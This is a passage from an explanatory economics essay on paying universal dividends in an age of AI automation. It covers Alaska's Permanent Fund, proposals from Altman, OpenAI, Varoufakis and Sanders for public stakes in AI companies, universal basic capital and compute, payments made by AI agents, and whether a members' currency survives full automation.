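Alaska owns most of the land its oil comes from, so oil companies pay the state royalties. The state constitution requires at least 25% of mineral royalties to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, and a statute raises this to 50% for leases issued after 1979, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. The legislature cannot spend these deposits, known as the principal. The fund invests them, and its rent, interest, dividends and gains from selling assets go into a separate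 account, which the legislature can spend from by a simple majority vote.

A 2018 law limits how much the legislature can withdraw from the Alaska Permanent Fund each year to 5% of the fund's average value over five years (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund*). For the 2027 financial year the average is $79.9 billion, so the limit is about $4.0 billion, or roughly $5,400 for each of Alaska's about 740,000 residents.

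Residents receive much less than that because the same money also pays for state services, and since 2017 the legislature has set the size of the dividend each year. The payment peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 (Schena, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, 2026). It was $1,702 in 2024, including an energy rebate (Petersburg Pilot, *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3*, 2024), and $1,000 in 2025 (Alaska Department of Revenue, *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount*, 2025).

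Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend of $1,000 was expected to cost $685.3 million, about 18% of what the state drew from the fund that financial year (Juneau Empire, *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). It was the lowest dividend ever after inflation (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, 2026). The 2026 payment was $1,200, including $200 in energy relief (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). The extra $200 came from unexpectedly high oil prices during the Iran war (Sabbatini, 2026).

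Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on overall employment, although critics of unconditional payments often expect people to stop working. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states, chosen to resemble it before the dividend began. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. They attribute these results to some people working less while others found jobs because recipients spent the money at local businesses. Employment did better in sectors that serve local customers than in those that compete with producers elsewhere.

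The finding is good evidence about payments of one or two thousand dollars a year, which few people could live on, but weaker evidence about a dividend large enough to replace a wage. The local hiring might also disappear in an automated economy, where a restaurant with more customers could buy another machine instead of hiring staff.

Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska estimated in 2016 that Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend kept between 15,000 and 25,000 Alaskans a year above the poverty line. The size of the payment matters most to families with little other income from property. Across the United States, the middle fifth of households averaged about $1,300 in interest, dividends, rent and similar income in 2024, and the highest fifth about $10,200. *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* (Keithley, 2026) uses these figures to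 argue for a larger dividend. A family of four in Alaska received $4,800 in Permanent Fund dividends in 2026, more than three times the middle fifth's average.

Mouhcine Guettabi and other economists have found that Alaska's dividend benefits children, but a 2017 study by Kyle Kozminski and Jungho Baek found that it was associated with higher income inequality in both the short and long run. An equal payment immediately narrows relative income gaps, so any widening would have to come later, perhaps because richer families invest the money while poorer ones spend it. Alaska's economy also rises and falls with oil, which makes the dividend's effect hard to isolate.

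### Four plans for a share of AI companies

Alaska's government already owned the oil, but a fund for AI would first have to get hold of private companies' shares.

Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, proposed in 2016 that every company selling shares to the public for the first time should give a percentage of its stock to a "Commons Capital Depository". The depository would use the dividends from these shares to pay everyone a universal basic dividend. In the essay, published by the World Economic Forum as *A 'simple policy' to make a universal basic income a reality*, Varoufakis rejects funding the payments through taxes because that would take money from some people to pay others. He argues that society has already invested in companies, for example through government grants that helped fund parts of every smartphone, and has never received a return. His argument is similar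 to Douglas's argument about cultural heritage.

Varoufakis leaves the percentage to politicians. If companies worth $1 trillion listed each year and gave up 10% of their shares, the depository would gain $100 billion a year. After 20 years, ignoring growth in share prices, it would own about $5,900 of stock per American. A 4% payout would give each person about $235 a year. Companies that had already listed would contribute nothing, and others could avoid the rule by staying private. No government has adopted the proposal.

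Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposes an American Equity Fund. Every year, companies above a certain size would pay the fund 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Every adult would receive an equal portion of both. Altman expected the fund to pay each of 250 million adults about $13,500 a year within a decade.

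Altman's estimate assumes that American companies, then worth about $50 trillion, and private land, worth about $30 trillion, would both double in value. A 2.5% tax on that $160 trillion would raise $4 trillion a year. If the tax lowered prices by 15%, it would raise $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 per adult. The payment is so large because people would receive the shares themselves, which they could sell. If everyone kept their shares, citizens would own 22% of the companies after ten years and half after about 27. Altman's plan never became a bill.

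OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 with a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the paper's proposal for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The fund would invest in AI companies and in the firms that adopt their products, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's paper left governments and AI companies to decide where the fund's first assets would come from, a gap that Tech Policy Press criticised. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". In August, OpenAI awarded grants to 14 independent projects on related questions (OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026)).

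A possible source of assets emerged in the summer, when OpenAI discussed giving the US government a 5% stake and hoped other AI companies would do the same. OpenAI would donate the shares, and no terms were final, according to The Free Press Journal. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks in July as very preliminary and reported that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. The Fulcrum reports that the fund in Altman's plan would start with $800 billion in assets. At a 4% payout, each American would receive about $94 a year.

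Senator Bernie Sanders would take ten times as much. The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. It would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* sets out the main steps:

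- Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days, so that the public received shares only in the AI part.
- The Treasury would transfer the shares to a fund run by seven commissioners, whom the president would nominate from a list supplied by Congress.
- Each year the fund would pay out 5% of its market value, partly as cash to the public and partly for services such as health care, education and housing.

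Sanders estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people if nothing went to services. Schena reports that about seven in ten Americans supported the idea in a June survey, but Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

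### How large a stake replaces a wage

If the public owned 10% of a company worth $1.75 trillion, its stake would be worth $175 billion, or about $515 for each of 340 million Americans. A fund that held the stake and paid out 4% of its value each year would give each person about $21 a year.

At the same payout rate, paying everyone $1,000 a month would require $300,000 of assets per person, or $102 trillion in total. That is more than one and a half times the value of all the stocks and mutual funds that American households hold outside retirement accounts. Alaska's fund, which Schena values at $91 billion, holds about $123,000 per resident after fifty years. Norway's state oil fund holds $1.8 trillion for 5.6 million people, or about $320,000 each, so it could pay every Norwegian $1,000 a month, but Norway spends the income on public services.

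In the small economy, a fund that owned half the machines would have to pay out all its profits to replace the lost wages. A fund that owned all the machines, worth 8,000, and paid out 4% of their value each year would give each person 3.2, less than the lost wage of 4.

Growth would close the rest of the gap. The table shows how many years it would take for a non-owner's wage and dividend together to reach the former income of 6, if wages, output and the value of the machines all grow at the same rate and the fund pays out 4% of the value of its stake.

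| Public stake | Non-owner's income at the start | 3% growth | 10% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 38 years | 12 years | 5 years |
| 10% | 2.32 | 33 years | 10 years | 4 years |
| 25% | 2.8 | 26 years | 8 years | 3 years |
| 50% | 3.6 | 18 years | 6 years | 2 years |

A 10% stake helps about as much as creating new money at stable prices. A 50% stake more than halves the wait if growth is slow, which is when people would need it most.

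A share fund also insures people against automation in a way that a fixed payment cannot. If AI replaces few workers, the dividend stays small, but people keep their wages. If the United States repeated the small economy's experience, about $11 trillion a year in pay would become profit. At ten times yearly profit, that would add about $110 trillion to the value of shares. If all of that gain went to companies covered by Sanders's bill, the fund's 5% payout would rise by about $8,000 per person, roughly a quarter of the average loss in pay.

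The fund would have difficulty paying out 5% of its value in cash each year. Fast-growing companies usually reinvest their profits, and many pay no dividends. The fund would then have to sell shares every year, and a 50% stake would fall to about 30% after ten years. The remaining shares might still be worth more than the original stake, but the public would own a steadily smaller part of the machines.

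### Share prices, new companies and foreign owners

Taking the tax in shares avoids an argument over what a private company is worth, since half the shares are half the company at any price. It also spares founders from selling shares to raise cash. But share prices determine how much the fund can pay. Bernie Sanders's Senate office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that if AI companies lose value, the companies will bear the losses and the government will not. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. If the fund's $7 trillion fell by half, the $1,030 payment would fall to $515. Alaska reduces such swings by averaging over five years, so halving the fund's value in one year would lower the average by only about a tenth.

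A fund that owns only AI companies also depends on those companies keeping the gains from AI. OpenAI's more diversified fund would do better than Sanders's if competition passed those gains on to firms that use AI and their customers, but worse if a few AI companies took most of the profits.

The strongest objection is that the policy would discourage investment. Someone in the small economy who pays 100 for a new machine expects to earn 10 a year. If the state will take half the machine without paying, the investor can expect only 5. An investor who requires an 8% return would then build only machines that earn at least 16% before the state takes its half. A surprise tax on existing machines does not have this effect unless investors expect it to happen again, because the machines have already been built.

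Sanders's tax would apply to every new AI company when its AI sales reached $200 million, although he calls it a one-time measure. A founder with sales of $199 million would lose half the company by winning one more large customer. Altman's levy avoids this sudden loss if a company's size determines only when the 2.5% starts, but it recurs every year and lowers share prices. In the small economy, it would take 200 a year from machines worth 8,000. If investors still wanted a 10% return after paying it, the machines' value would fall to 6,400 and the levy would raise 160, or 1.6 per person.

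A state can avoid discouraging investors by paying for its stake. In August 2025 the US government took 9.9% of the chip maker Intel in return for about $8.9 billion in subsidies, and the shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, according to Axios. The gain was roughly $105 per American, but the government has no plan to pay it out. Taxpayers would have lost money if the shares had fallen, and buying half of the AI industry at today's prices would cost $7 trillion.

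Critics of the bill quoted by The Center Square expect AI companies to move abroad. The bill would keep taxing companies that left if managers still ran them from the United States or if most of the shareholders stayed the same. It could do little about a founder who started a new company in London or Singapore.

Foreigners own a substantial part of American companies, so the tax would take shares from, for example, a Canadian teachers' pension fund and give the income to Americans. Foreign governments could demand compensation or retaliate against American investors. The fund would also pay nothing to a call-centre worker in Manila who lost a job to an American AI model, and the Philippine government has no power to tax the shares of a company in San Francisco. It could tax the company's local sales or buy its shares on the open market, as Norway does, but it would need money to buy them.

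Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* summarises two further objections from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. The first is that Alaska and Norway invested revenue from resources the state already owned, whereas Sanders would take private property. Sanders would answer that the heritage argument applies to the knowledge AI companies trained their models on. DeHaven also doubts that a government can regulate companies fairly while it profits from them, an objection that applies even to a donated 5% stake.

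### Universal basic capital

Universal basic capital would give the shares to individuals instead of keeping them in a public fund, so it would also change who controls the companies.

The investor Nicolas Berggruen and the writer Nathan Gardels argue that giving people shares deals with inequality earlier than taxes and payments do. Their *Universal Basic Capital* starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's observation that inequality grows when the return on capital exceeds economic growth. A basic income leaves the ownership of capital unchanged, but people who own shares also benefit when the shares rise in value.

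In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) raise the obvious alternative: a government could pay people cash and let them buy shares if they wanted to. They give three reasons why it might not: people may save too little, widespread ownership may protect everyone from a powerful few, and a large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers.

If people may sell their shares, ownership can become concentrated again. If the small economy's government split half the machines equally, everyone would get machines worth 40, which earn 4 a year. Someone who sold them could spend 4 a year for ten years and would then have only a wage of 2. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs for a few dollars or a bottle of vodka. A small group soon owned most of the valuable companies. A ban on selling would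 prevent this, but shares that people could neither sell nor borrow against would be much like a dividend from a public fund.

Most existing schemes also rely on wages. Berggruen and Gardels regard Australia's retirement system as perhaps the best example of workers sharing in productivity growth. Employers there now pay 12% of each worker's wage into an investment account. In the small economy, that contribution would fall from 0.72 a year to 0.24 when wages fell from 6 to 2, so the scheme would shrink as people needed it more.

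Berggruen and Gardels suggest taxing companies that profit from the public's data, so that funding does not rely on wages. Consultants who studied a version for California estimated that a 1% tax on such revenue would have raised $434 million in 2021, or about $11 per resident. That version did not tax the building of AI models, which Berggruen and Gardels think the tax should now cover. But even a tax that raised fifty times as much would add only $550 a year to each resident's account.

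The United States has begun a small version. Under a law passed in July 2025, children born from 2025 to 2028 receive $1,000 in a "Trump Account" invested in American shares, which they cannot withdraw before they turn 18. At a 7% return, the $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by then, enough to provide $135 a year at a 4% payout. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, and a child whose parents paid in the maximum for 18 years would have about $173,000. The scheme therefore gives every child some capital but could widen the wealth gap between them. Axios reports that Anthropic has proposed accounts that would give priority to people whose jobs are most exposed to AI. Congress has not passed such a plan.

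### Universal basic compute

Altman has proposed or backed several forms of dividend in the last decade. In 2016 he announced a study of basic income, which later paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years. He then co-founded the company behind World, and in 2021 he proposed the American Equity Fund. In March 2024 he predicted that compute (computing power) would be "the currency of the future". Two months later he suggested that universal basic compute might replace basic income.

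In that version, everyone would receive a slice of a future model such as GPT-7, which they could use, sell or donate. Altman reasoned that a slice of a very productive AI could be worth more than cash. In 2025 he suggested splitting part of the world's yearly AI output equally among its 8 billion people, who could sell or pool their portions. In its 2026 paper, OpenAI returned to proposing shares and cash.

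OpenAI already gives away some computing power. About 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to the company, and anyone can use a limited version for free. Users cannot sell what they don't use, though, so it saves them money without giving them an income.

A person who needs money for rent must sell their claim to computing power, and its price depends on what it entitles the holder to. That could be a fixed quantity of usage, such as a million answers of a given quality, or a fixed share of capacity, such as a hundred-millionth of what a company's data centres can produce. The two have very different values over time because AI is getting cheaper so fast.

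The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of about 13 each year. If this continues, a claim on a fixed quantity of usage worth $1,000 today will be worth $77 in a year, $6 in two years and less than 50 cents in three. The claim would lose about 19% of its value every month, compared with 7% a year for a balance in Circles. It would still produce the same answers, so someone who wanted them would lose nothing by waiting, but it could not be used to save for retirement.

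The value of a fixed share of capacity is

value = share × price per unit of usage × units sold

If the price falls to a thirteenth and the data centres sell 13 times as much, the share keeps its value. The table shows what a claim initially worth $1,000 would be worth after a year.

| Growth in AI usage over the year | Claim on a fixed quantity | Claim on a fixed share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
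| 5-fold | $77 | $385 |
| 13-fold | $77 | $1,000 |
| 30-fold | $77 | $2,310 |

The share of capacity is the better promise if people keep finding new uses for AI. Demand has been strong enough that one executive quoted by Axios, whose company sells access to chips, complained of rising prices and long queues for them, even as the cost of any given result fell. Both can happen at once because customers keep switching to newer models that need more computing.

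A lasting share of capacity is expensive to provide, however, because somebody has to keep replacing the chips. If a company sells computing for 100 and spends 80 on chips, electricity and staff, it makes a profit of 20. Giving away 10% of its shares costs its owners 2. Giving away 10% of its capacity costs them 10, half their profit, because the company still pays to run the part it gives away. Giving away half its capacity would leave it with a loss of 30.

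That also explains the main advantage of compute over shares. A company can hold back dividends for years or move its profits abroad, but it cannot hide the usage it owes each person that month. But if the government wanted to pay people an income, it could take the same 10%, sell it in bulk to businesses and send out the cash. Most people would prefer that to finding a buyer for their own small portion, and firms that bought portions from millions of people would take part of the price.

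### Money backed by computing power or energy

Altman predicts that compute will become a currency. An issuer could print money and promise to exchange each unit for computing, as governments once exchanged banknotes for gold.

If each unit bought a fixed quantity of AI usage, shops would have to raise their prices about 13-fold a year to keep up with the fall in the cost of AI. A loaf priced at 1 unit today would cost 13 in a year and 169 in two. Lenders would charge enormous interest, and workers would want to be paid daily. Linking each unit to a share of capacity would avoid this steady loss, but the unit's value would then move with the profits and prospects of the AI industry, as the value of shares does. Few people would want their rent set in a unit that fluctuates in this way.

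Energy is a more promising choice because its price changes much more slowly. Henry Ford suggested a currency based on electricity in 1921. In the 1930s the American Technocracy movement, which wanted engineers to run the economy, proposed giving every adult an equal number of energy certificates. Holders could not transfer the certificates, which expired at the end of each accounting period. This was a universal dividend in energy, though it worked more like a ration than money.

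An issuer today could promise one kilowatt-hour of electricity for each unit of its currency. After inflation, American households pay roughly what they paid for electricity in the 1990s, so savings in this currency would have kept their value far better than savings in AI usage. But a kilowatt-hour can be almost worthless at noon in sunny Texas and expensive on a winter evening in New York, and the issuer cannot cheaply store the first to deliver the second. The promise would therefore have to specify a place and an hour, or an average price.

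The issuer would also need the electricity. Giving each American 1,000 units a year would take 340 billion kilowatt-hours, about 8% of what the country generates. Each person's share would be worth around $180 at household prices. A state that owned enough power stations to supply this could sell the electricity and pay everyone the proceeds in dollars, without changing the monetary system.

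## Currencies when software does the buying and selling

People leave money in accounts for months because moving it takes effort, and a currency with a holding charge raises part of its revenue from that delay. AI agents, software that pursues a task over many steps and can make purchases itself, can move money within seconds at almost no cost. They also buy from other software, which receives no dividend and does not need goods such as food.

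### How agents pay

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* distinguishes two kinds of purchase. When an agent books a flight for someone, the payment is the size of an ordinary online purchase and can run over the card networks. When one program buys from another, such as a single database search, the price is often under a cent, and a fixed card fee would be far higher.

Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, lists four main standards for purchases through AI agents. Google's AP2 lets a shop check that a user authorised the agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets people buy from shops inside a conversation with an AI assistant. MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, and x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025, handle payments between machines. The card companies are adding their own tools, including Mastercard's "Pay for Machines".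 Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, reports that Mastercard's head of product sees the arrival of personal agents such as Meta's Muse as a "turning point". Merchants will probably have to support several standards, since PYMNTS (2026), in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, expects no single winner.

In x402, an agent asks a server for something, and the server replies with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay, without a person approving the purchase. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, records the payment on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and covers the network fee.

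Nearly all of this money is dollars in another form. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value paid through x402 was in USDC, a stablecoin whose issuer promises to exchange each token for a dollar. The issuer, Circle, is unrelated to the Circles currency.

### Counting real purchases

Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. Most of them were probably not purchases. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced the flow of money on Base. In 21% of payments, the money returned to the payer or never left a closed group of accounts. Another 64% were within groups of linked accounts. One operator used 337 wallets to make 31.6 million payments to its own collecting account, which sent 98% of the money back to the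 wallet that had funded them. This costs operators very little because facilitators pay the network fees, which totaled about $356,000 for all the payments in the study.

| Count | Period | Payments | Total value | After removing tests and internal payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | Between $0.2 million and $20.3 million |
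| Hodge, three blockchains | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
| Visa, x402 | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million after removal | Not comparable | $15.0 million |

Even the last column includes ordinary scripts as well as AI agents. Hodge estimates that agents account for 0.6% to 7.5% of the $25.6 million, or $150,000 to $1.9 million. The lower figure depends on a strict test that may miss agents built to buy one thing repeatedly.

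Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reached a much larger total by counting every payment that used the same kind of signature on five blockchains in August. But 88% of the money passed through one contract that moves dollars between blockchains. Bitquery excluded that contract and two repetitive flows, one of them from a single wallet on Base that paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days. That left about 2.2 million small software payments a month. The median seller on Base earned $2.50 in August.

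These ledgers don't include what agents buy with a person's card, which is probably the larger sum. Quartz cites a McKinsey forecast that agents will make $3 trillion to $5 trillion in purchases of all kinds a year by 2030. The public evidence shows that machine payments work and are made in dollars, but it can't show how agents will manage the savings of millions of people.

### Faster money, smaller dividends

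New units cover a share (r + g) / (V × (1 + g)) of members' spending, where r is the yearly loss of value, g is the yearly growth in membership, and V is the velocity, or the average number of times a unit is spent in a year. If units lose 7% of their value each year and membership grows by 2%, that share is 8.8% divided by V.

| Velocity | Money people hold, as time's worth of spending | Share of spending that new units cover |
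|---|---|---|
| 1 | One year | 8.8% |
| 2 | Six months | 4.4% |
| 5 | 73 days | 1.8% |
| 12 | One month | 0.7% |
| 52 | One week | 0.2% |

An agent that pays bills on the day they fall due and keeps everything else in shares could cut its owner's money balance to a week or two of spending. In the small economy, if velocity rises from 2 to 10, people need only 100 of money, at today's prices, to buy the same 1,000 of goods. The yearly dividend falls from 35 to 7, or 0.07 per person. If the same 500 units stayed in circulation, there would also be a one-time fivefold rise in prices, and people who still held money would lose 80% of its purchasing power. People with the quickest agents would sell their money early and avoid much of that loss.

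A state dividend would shrink in the same way. Seven percent of M2 is about $4,800 per American, but it would be about $960 if velocity were five times what it is today.

No one has measured this effect yet. Agents have become quicker to start spending. Grigera Naón reports that in the Chainalysis data, the median time from a wallet's first deposit to its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. But the time to first payment doesn't show how fast a wallet spends the rest of its money, since one that receives $100 and spends one cent after 18 minutes still holds $99.99. Payment counts don't measure V either, because they include money that an operator sends round in circles, while V counts only spending on newly produced goods.

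People also hold money for emergencies and because a full account is reassuring, and an agent would follow those wishes. Velocity might therefore rise much less than fivefold, particularly in a currency that paid interest. A currency with a 7% holding charge gives people an incentive to spend it instead.

An issuer could compensate by making money lose value faster. In Cagan's model, where each extra point of money growth cut the small economy's money holdings by 1%, the most an issuer could collect was 184 a year. If software agents made people respond five times as strongly, the maximum would fall to 37, at a money growth rate of 20%. Benati doubts that revenue has a peak, but a stronger response would still lower revenue at any given rate of money growth.

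### Leaving the currency or never entering it

A balance worth $100 in Circles loses about 2 cents a day. Few people would spend five minutes to save that, but a software agent will if the transfer costs less than the loss. Keynes's objection that holders of stamped money would switch to substitutes becomes more serious when software can make the switch every evening. Yield.xyz (2026), a company that connects software to interest-paying products, announced in July that any agent with a wallet could move money among more than 3,300 such products.

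Agents can't all leave a currency at once, because someone always holds each unit. Suppose shops' agents offer 1,000 units a day for dollars, while people who want to buy from members need only 200. The price of a unit then falls until somebody wants the other 800. Members still create one unit an hour, but each unit buys less.

Software agents can also avoid using a members' currency. A bakery might take Circles from its customers while its agents order flour, electricity and delivery in USDC. In July, Circle (2026) opened a marketplace where agents don't need an account to look up services that accept USDC. If most production consists of software buying from software, a members' currency would be used only for the final sale to a person.

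The interest on the dollars behind USDC goes to its issuer and the issuer's business partners. If software agents held $300 billion in such tokens and the reserves earned 4%, issuers would collect $12 billion a year, or about $35 per American. A government could tax that income and pay it out as a modest dividend without requiring anyone to accept a new currency.

The proposal for a 20% charge on payments to people avoids the velocity problem because it charges transfers rather than balances. But agents could keep a private tally of what they owe each other and pay only the difference. If one owes 100 and the other owes 95, the issuer's ledger would record a single payment of 5, and the charge would raise 1 instead of 39. Employers, shops and customers could do this today, but the bookkeeping, which would be trivial for software, is a nuisance for them.

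### Accounts that software holds

If agents could collect a dividend, anyone could create a thousand of them and collect a thousand payments, so Köppelmann and colleagues ask agents to use organisation accounts. According to the Circles documentation, these accounts need no invitation, cannot create units and always pay the 7% charge, so an agent that doesn't trade only loses units, while a person keeps receiving new ones.

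That difference gives operators a reason to register an agent as a person, and the ledger contains nothing that distinguishes the two. Circles now makes this slightly costly, because a member must pay 96 units to invite someone and the newcomer receives 48 as a bonus. An operator who invites a fake person therefore loses 48 units, which the fake account can create in two days. The main protection is still that other members may refuse the fake account's units, so the rule on organisation accounts works only as well as members can tell software from people.

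World takes another approach with AgentKit, a toolkit that lets someone who has passed its iris scan give an agent proof that a unique person stands behind it. The agent can show this proof to a website without revealing who the person is. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that the toolkit works with x402, so a seller can check for a human and take the payment in one exchange. One person can register many agents, according to Quartz. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that World has since opened the toolkit to individuals as well as developers.

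A dividend issuer could use the same proof to count people instead of agents. If all of a person's agents pass on the one code that World generates for that person and app, the issuer pays that person only once. This prevents duplicate payments but makes it easier to rent out a proof. On Idena, controllers had to pay people repeatedly to take a test themselves. Someone who has delegated their proof to an agent doesn't have to be present, and the agent could belong to whoever bought the delegation.

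World has a commercial reason to offer this. Its foundation hopes to fund itself with fees from the apps that use its proofs, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026).

### An island with one factory

Perfect identity checks and patient holders would still leave a currency that somebody has to accept. The argument that automation undermines acceptance has three premises:

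1. A currency that nobody promises to redeem is worth only what people will sell for it.
2. The owners of automated firms will accept it only if they can use it to get something they want.
3. When machines can do everything, the owners want nothing that the currency's members can supply.

If all three hold, the members cannot buy the machines' output with their own money, however much of it they create.

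Imagine an island of 100 people. One of them owns a factory that runs and repairs itself and makes everything the owner wants. The other 99 start a currency, and each creates 4 units a year. They offer the owner one unit for each loaf of bread. The owner could accept all 396 units but has nothing to spend them on, and doubling the number each person creates would not help.

Supporters can challenge the first premise by pointing out that money often has value simply because people expect others to accept it later. Köppelmann and colleagues support their claim of stable prices with an overlapping-generations model, a type of model in which young people sell goods for money because they will need to buy goods when they are old. The island's owner, by contrast, sells bread but never needs to buy anything, so nobody can expect the only bakery to accept the money. Members of Circles who trust one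 another commit to accepting each other's units for whatever they offer for Circles, but the owner is free not to join.

The second premise leaves out generosity. A loaf costs the owner almost nothing, and most people would give bread away rather than let 99 neighbours starve. But the owner could do this without taking any units, and could stop at any time, so the currency would only be a way of sharing out the gift.

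The third premise is the weakest, and a single exception can lead other owners to accept members' units. Suppose the island has ten factory owners, who trade bread, clothes and medicine among themselves, and only the clothes-maker wants something from the 99, such as live music. The baker will now accept members' units too, because the clothes-maker takes them as payment for coats. But if the clothes-maker spends the equivalent of 20 loaves a year on music, the 99 can buy only about 20 loaves' worth of goods a year from all ten owners together. Apart from gifts and any units the owners choose to save, members as a group can buy from owners only as much as they sell to them. A dividend changes which members spend that sum but doesn't increase it.

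### Taxes and laws that require acceptance

A government can create a need for the currency by collecting taxes in it. The German economist Georg Friedrich Knapp argued in 1905 that money owes its value to the state's willingness to take it for taxes. British colonial governments in Africa used this principle to make farmers work for wages, by demanding a yearly cash tax on every hut. On the island, the tax would put pressure on the factory owner instead. If the council taxes the owner 396 units a year, the owner has to sell something to the 99 to get them.

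How much bread the owner must give up depends on how many units exist relative to the tax. If the tax is 300 units and members create 396, there are 96 more than the owner needs, and hungry members will undercut one another until a unit buys very little bread. If the tax is 450, the owner can't find enough units and will offer more and more bread for each. Even when the numbers match, the owner has more bargaining power, because members need to eat today and the tax isn't due until December. The council can remove this uncertainty by setting the tax as a share of what the factory produces. At 40% of 1,000 goods a year, the 99 members receive about 4 each. The units then work like ration coupons, and the council could distribute the goods directly instead.

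A law that requires sellers to accept a currency achieves less by itself. Legal tender laws mostly cover debts, and no US federal law obliges a private shop to take cash for a purchase. A stricter law could oblige the owner to sell for members' units, but the owner could then charge a prohibitive price, so the law must also fix the price. In 1793, revolutionary France punished people who refused its paper money, the assignats, and set maximum prices, and many farmers held back their grain. A fully automated factory has no workers to strike, but its owner can cut its output to one person's needs. The council would then have to order a quantity as well, which amounts to running the factory.

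### Land and resources

If the 99 jointly own something the factory needs, such as the hill its ore comes from, they can charge for it in their own currency. The factory owner then has to sell them goods to get the money to pay for ore, so the currency has backing without any tax.

The outcome depends heavily on who owns the hill. If one islander owns it, that person gets the whole payment, and the dividend plays no part. If each of the 99 owns a separate plot with more than enough ore, they compete, and the price falls towards nothing. They can demand a large part of what the factory makes only if they sell jointly. Some would also be tempted to sell their plots outright for a year's food, which would leave them with no claim. In most countries, people without wages own little land, so a government would have to acquire the resources first, much as Gesell wanted it to buy all the land.

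This reply needs no tax collector, but it still relies on state power. The factory's machines could dig up the hill without paying if there were no court to recognise the 99 as the hill's owners and enforce its ruling.

### What people can do for one another

The 99 people who don't own the factory can cook, teach and build for one another without the owner's consent or government help, and a shared currency would help them start. If they still have their farms and tools, they can produce everything they did before the factory existed, so they are no poorer unless it takes the land, water or electricity they were using. A members' currency can't protect those resources, because the owner can buy them with goods that members want more than the currency.

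Some demand for people will probably survive any level of automation, since many people want a human nurse, priest, singer or chess opponent. As goods get cheaper, buyers can offer more of them for these services. An owner whose factory can bake 10,000 loaves a day might gladly give 99 of them for an afternoon's chess, but if all 99 islanders play chess and are hungry, one of them will offer to play for a single loaf. Only rare skills would fetch a high price. In the small economy, if each of the ten owners spent a tenth of their 82 on human services, the ninety non-owners would earn 82 between them, or 0.91 each, compared with the 4 each of them lost.

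### Partial automation

Machines cannot yet do everything, so owners still have to pay people. The table shows the small economy as the labour share falls, assuming a 7% holding charge and that people hold half a year's income in money. In the third column, owners use the members' currency for all their income. In the last column, they trade with one another in dollars and use the members' currency only to pay non-owners and sell to them.

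| Labour share | Wage of a non-owner | Net gain if owners use the currency for everything | Net gain if owners use it only with non-owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0.28 | 0.056 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.32 | 0.028 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.014 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

As wages disappear, which is the case supporters have in mind, the gain in the third column grows because non-owners hold less money and so lose less to the charge. But the owners' reason to hold the currency is that they buy from non-owners, and this reason weakens at the same rate as wages fall. When owners do only what suits them, the gain halves each time the labour share halves. Keeping the economy in the third column requires a tax or some other pressure on owners that grows as automation advances.

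The island is a long way off, since the labour share of American business was 52.8% in mid-2026. Roughly half of the price of a typical product goes to pay workers, either at the firm that sells it or at one of its suppliers. If workers all along that chain agreed to take members' units as pay, the firms could pass on about half of the units they received. A firm that spends 5% of its revenue on wages and the rest on purchases from other automated firms could accept units for about one sale in twenty.

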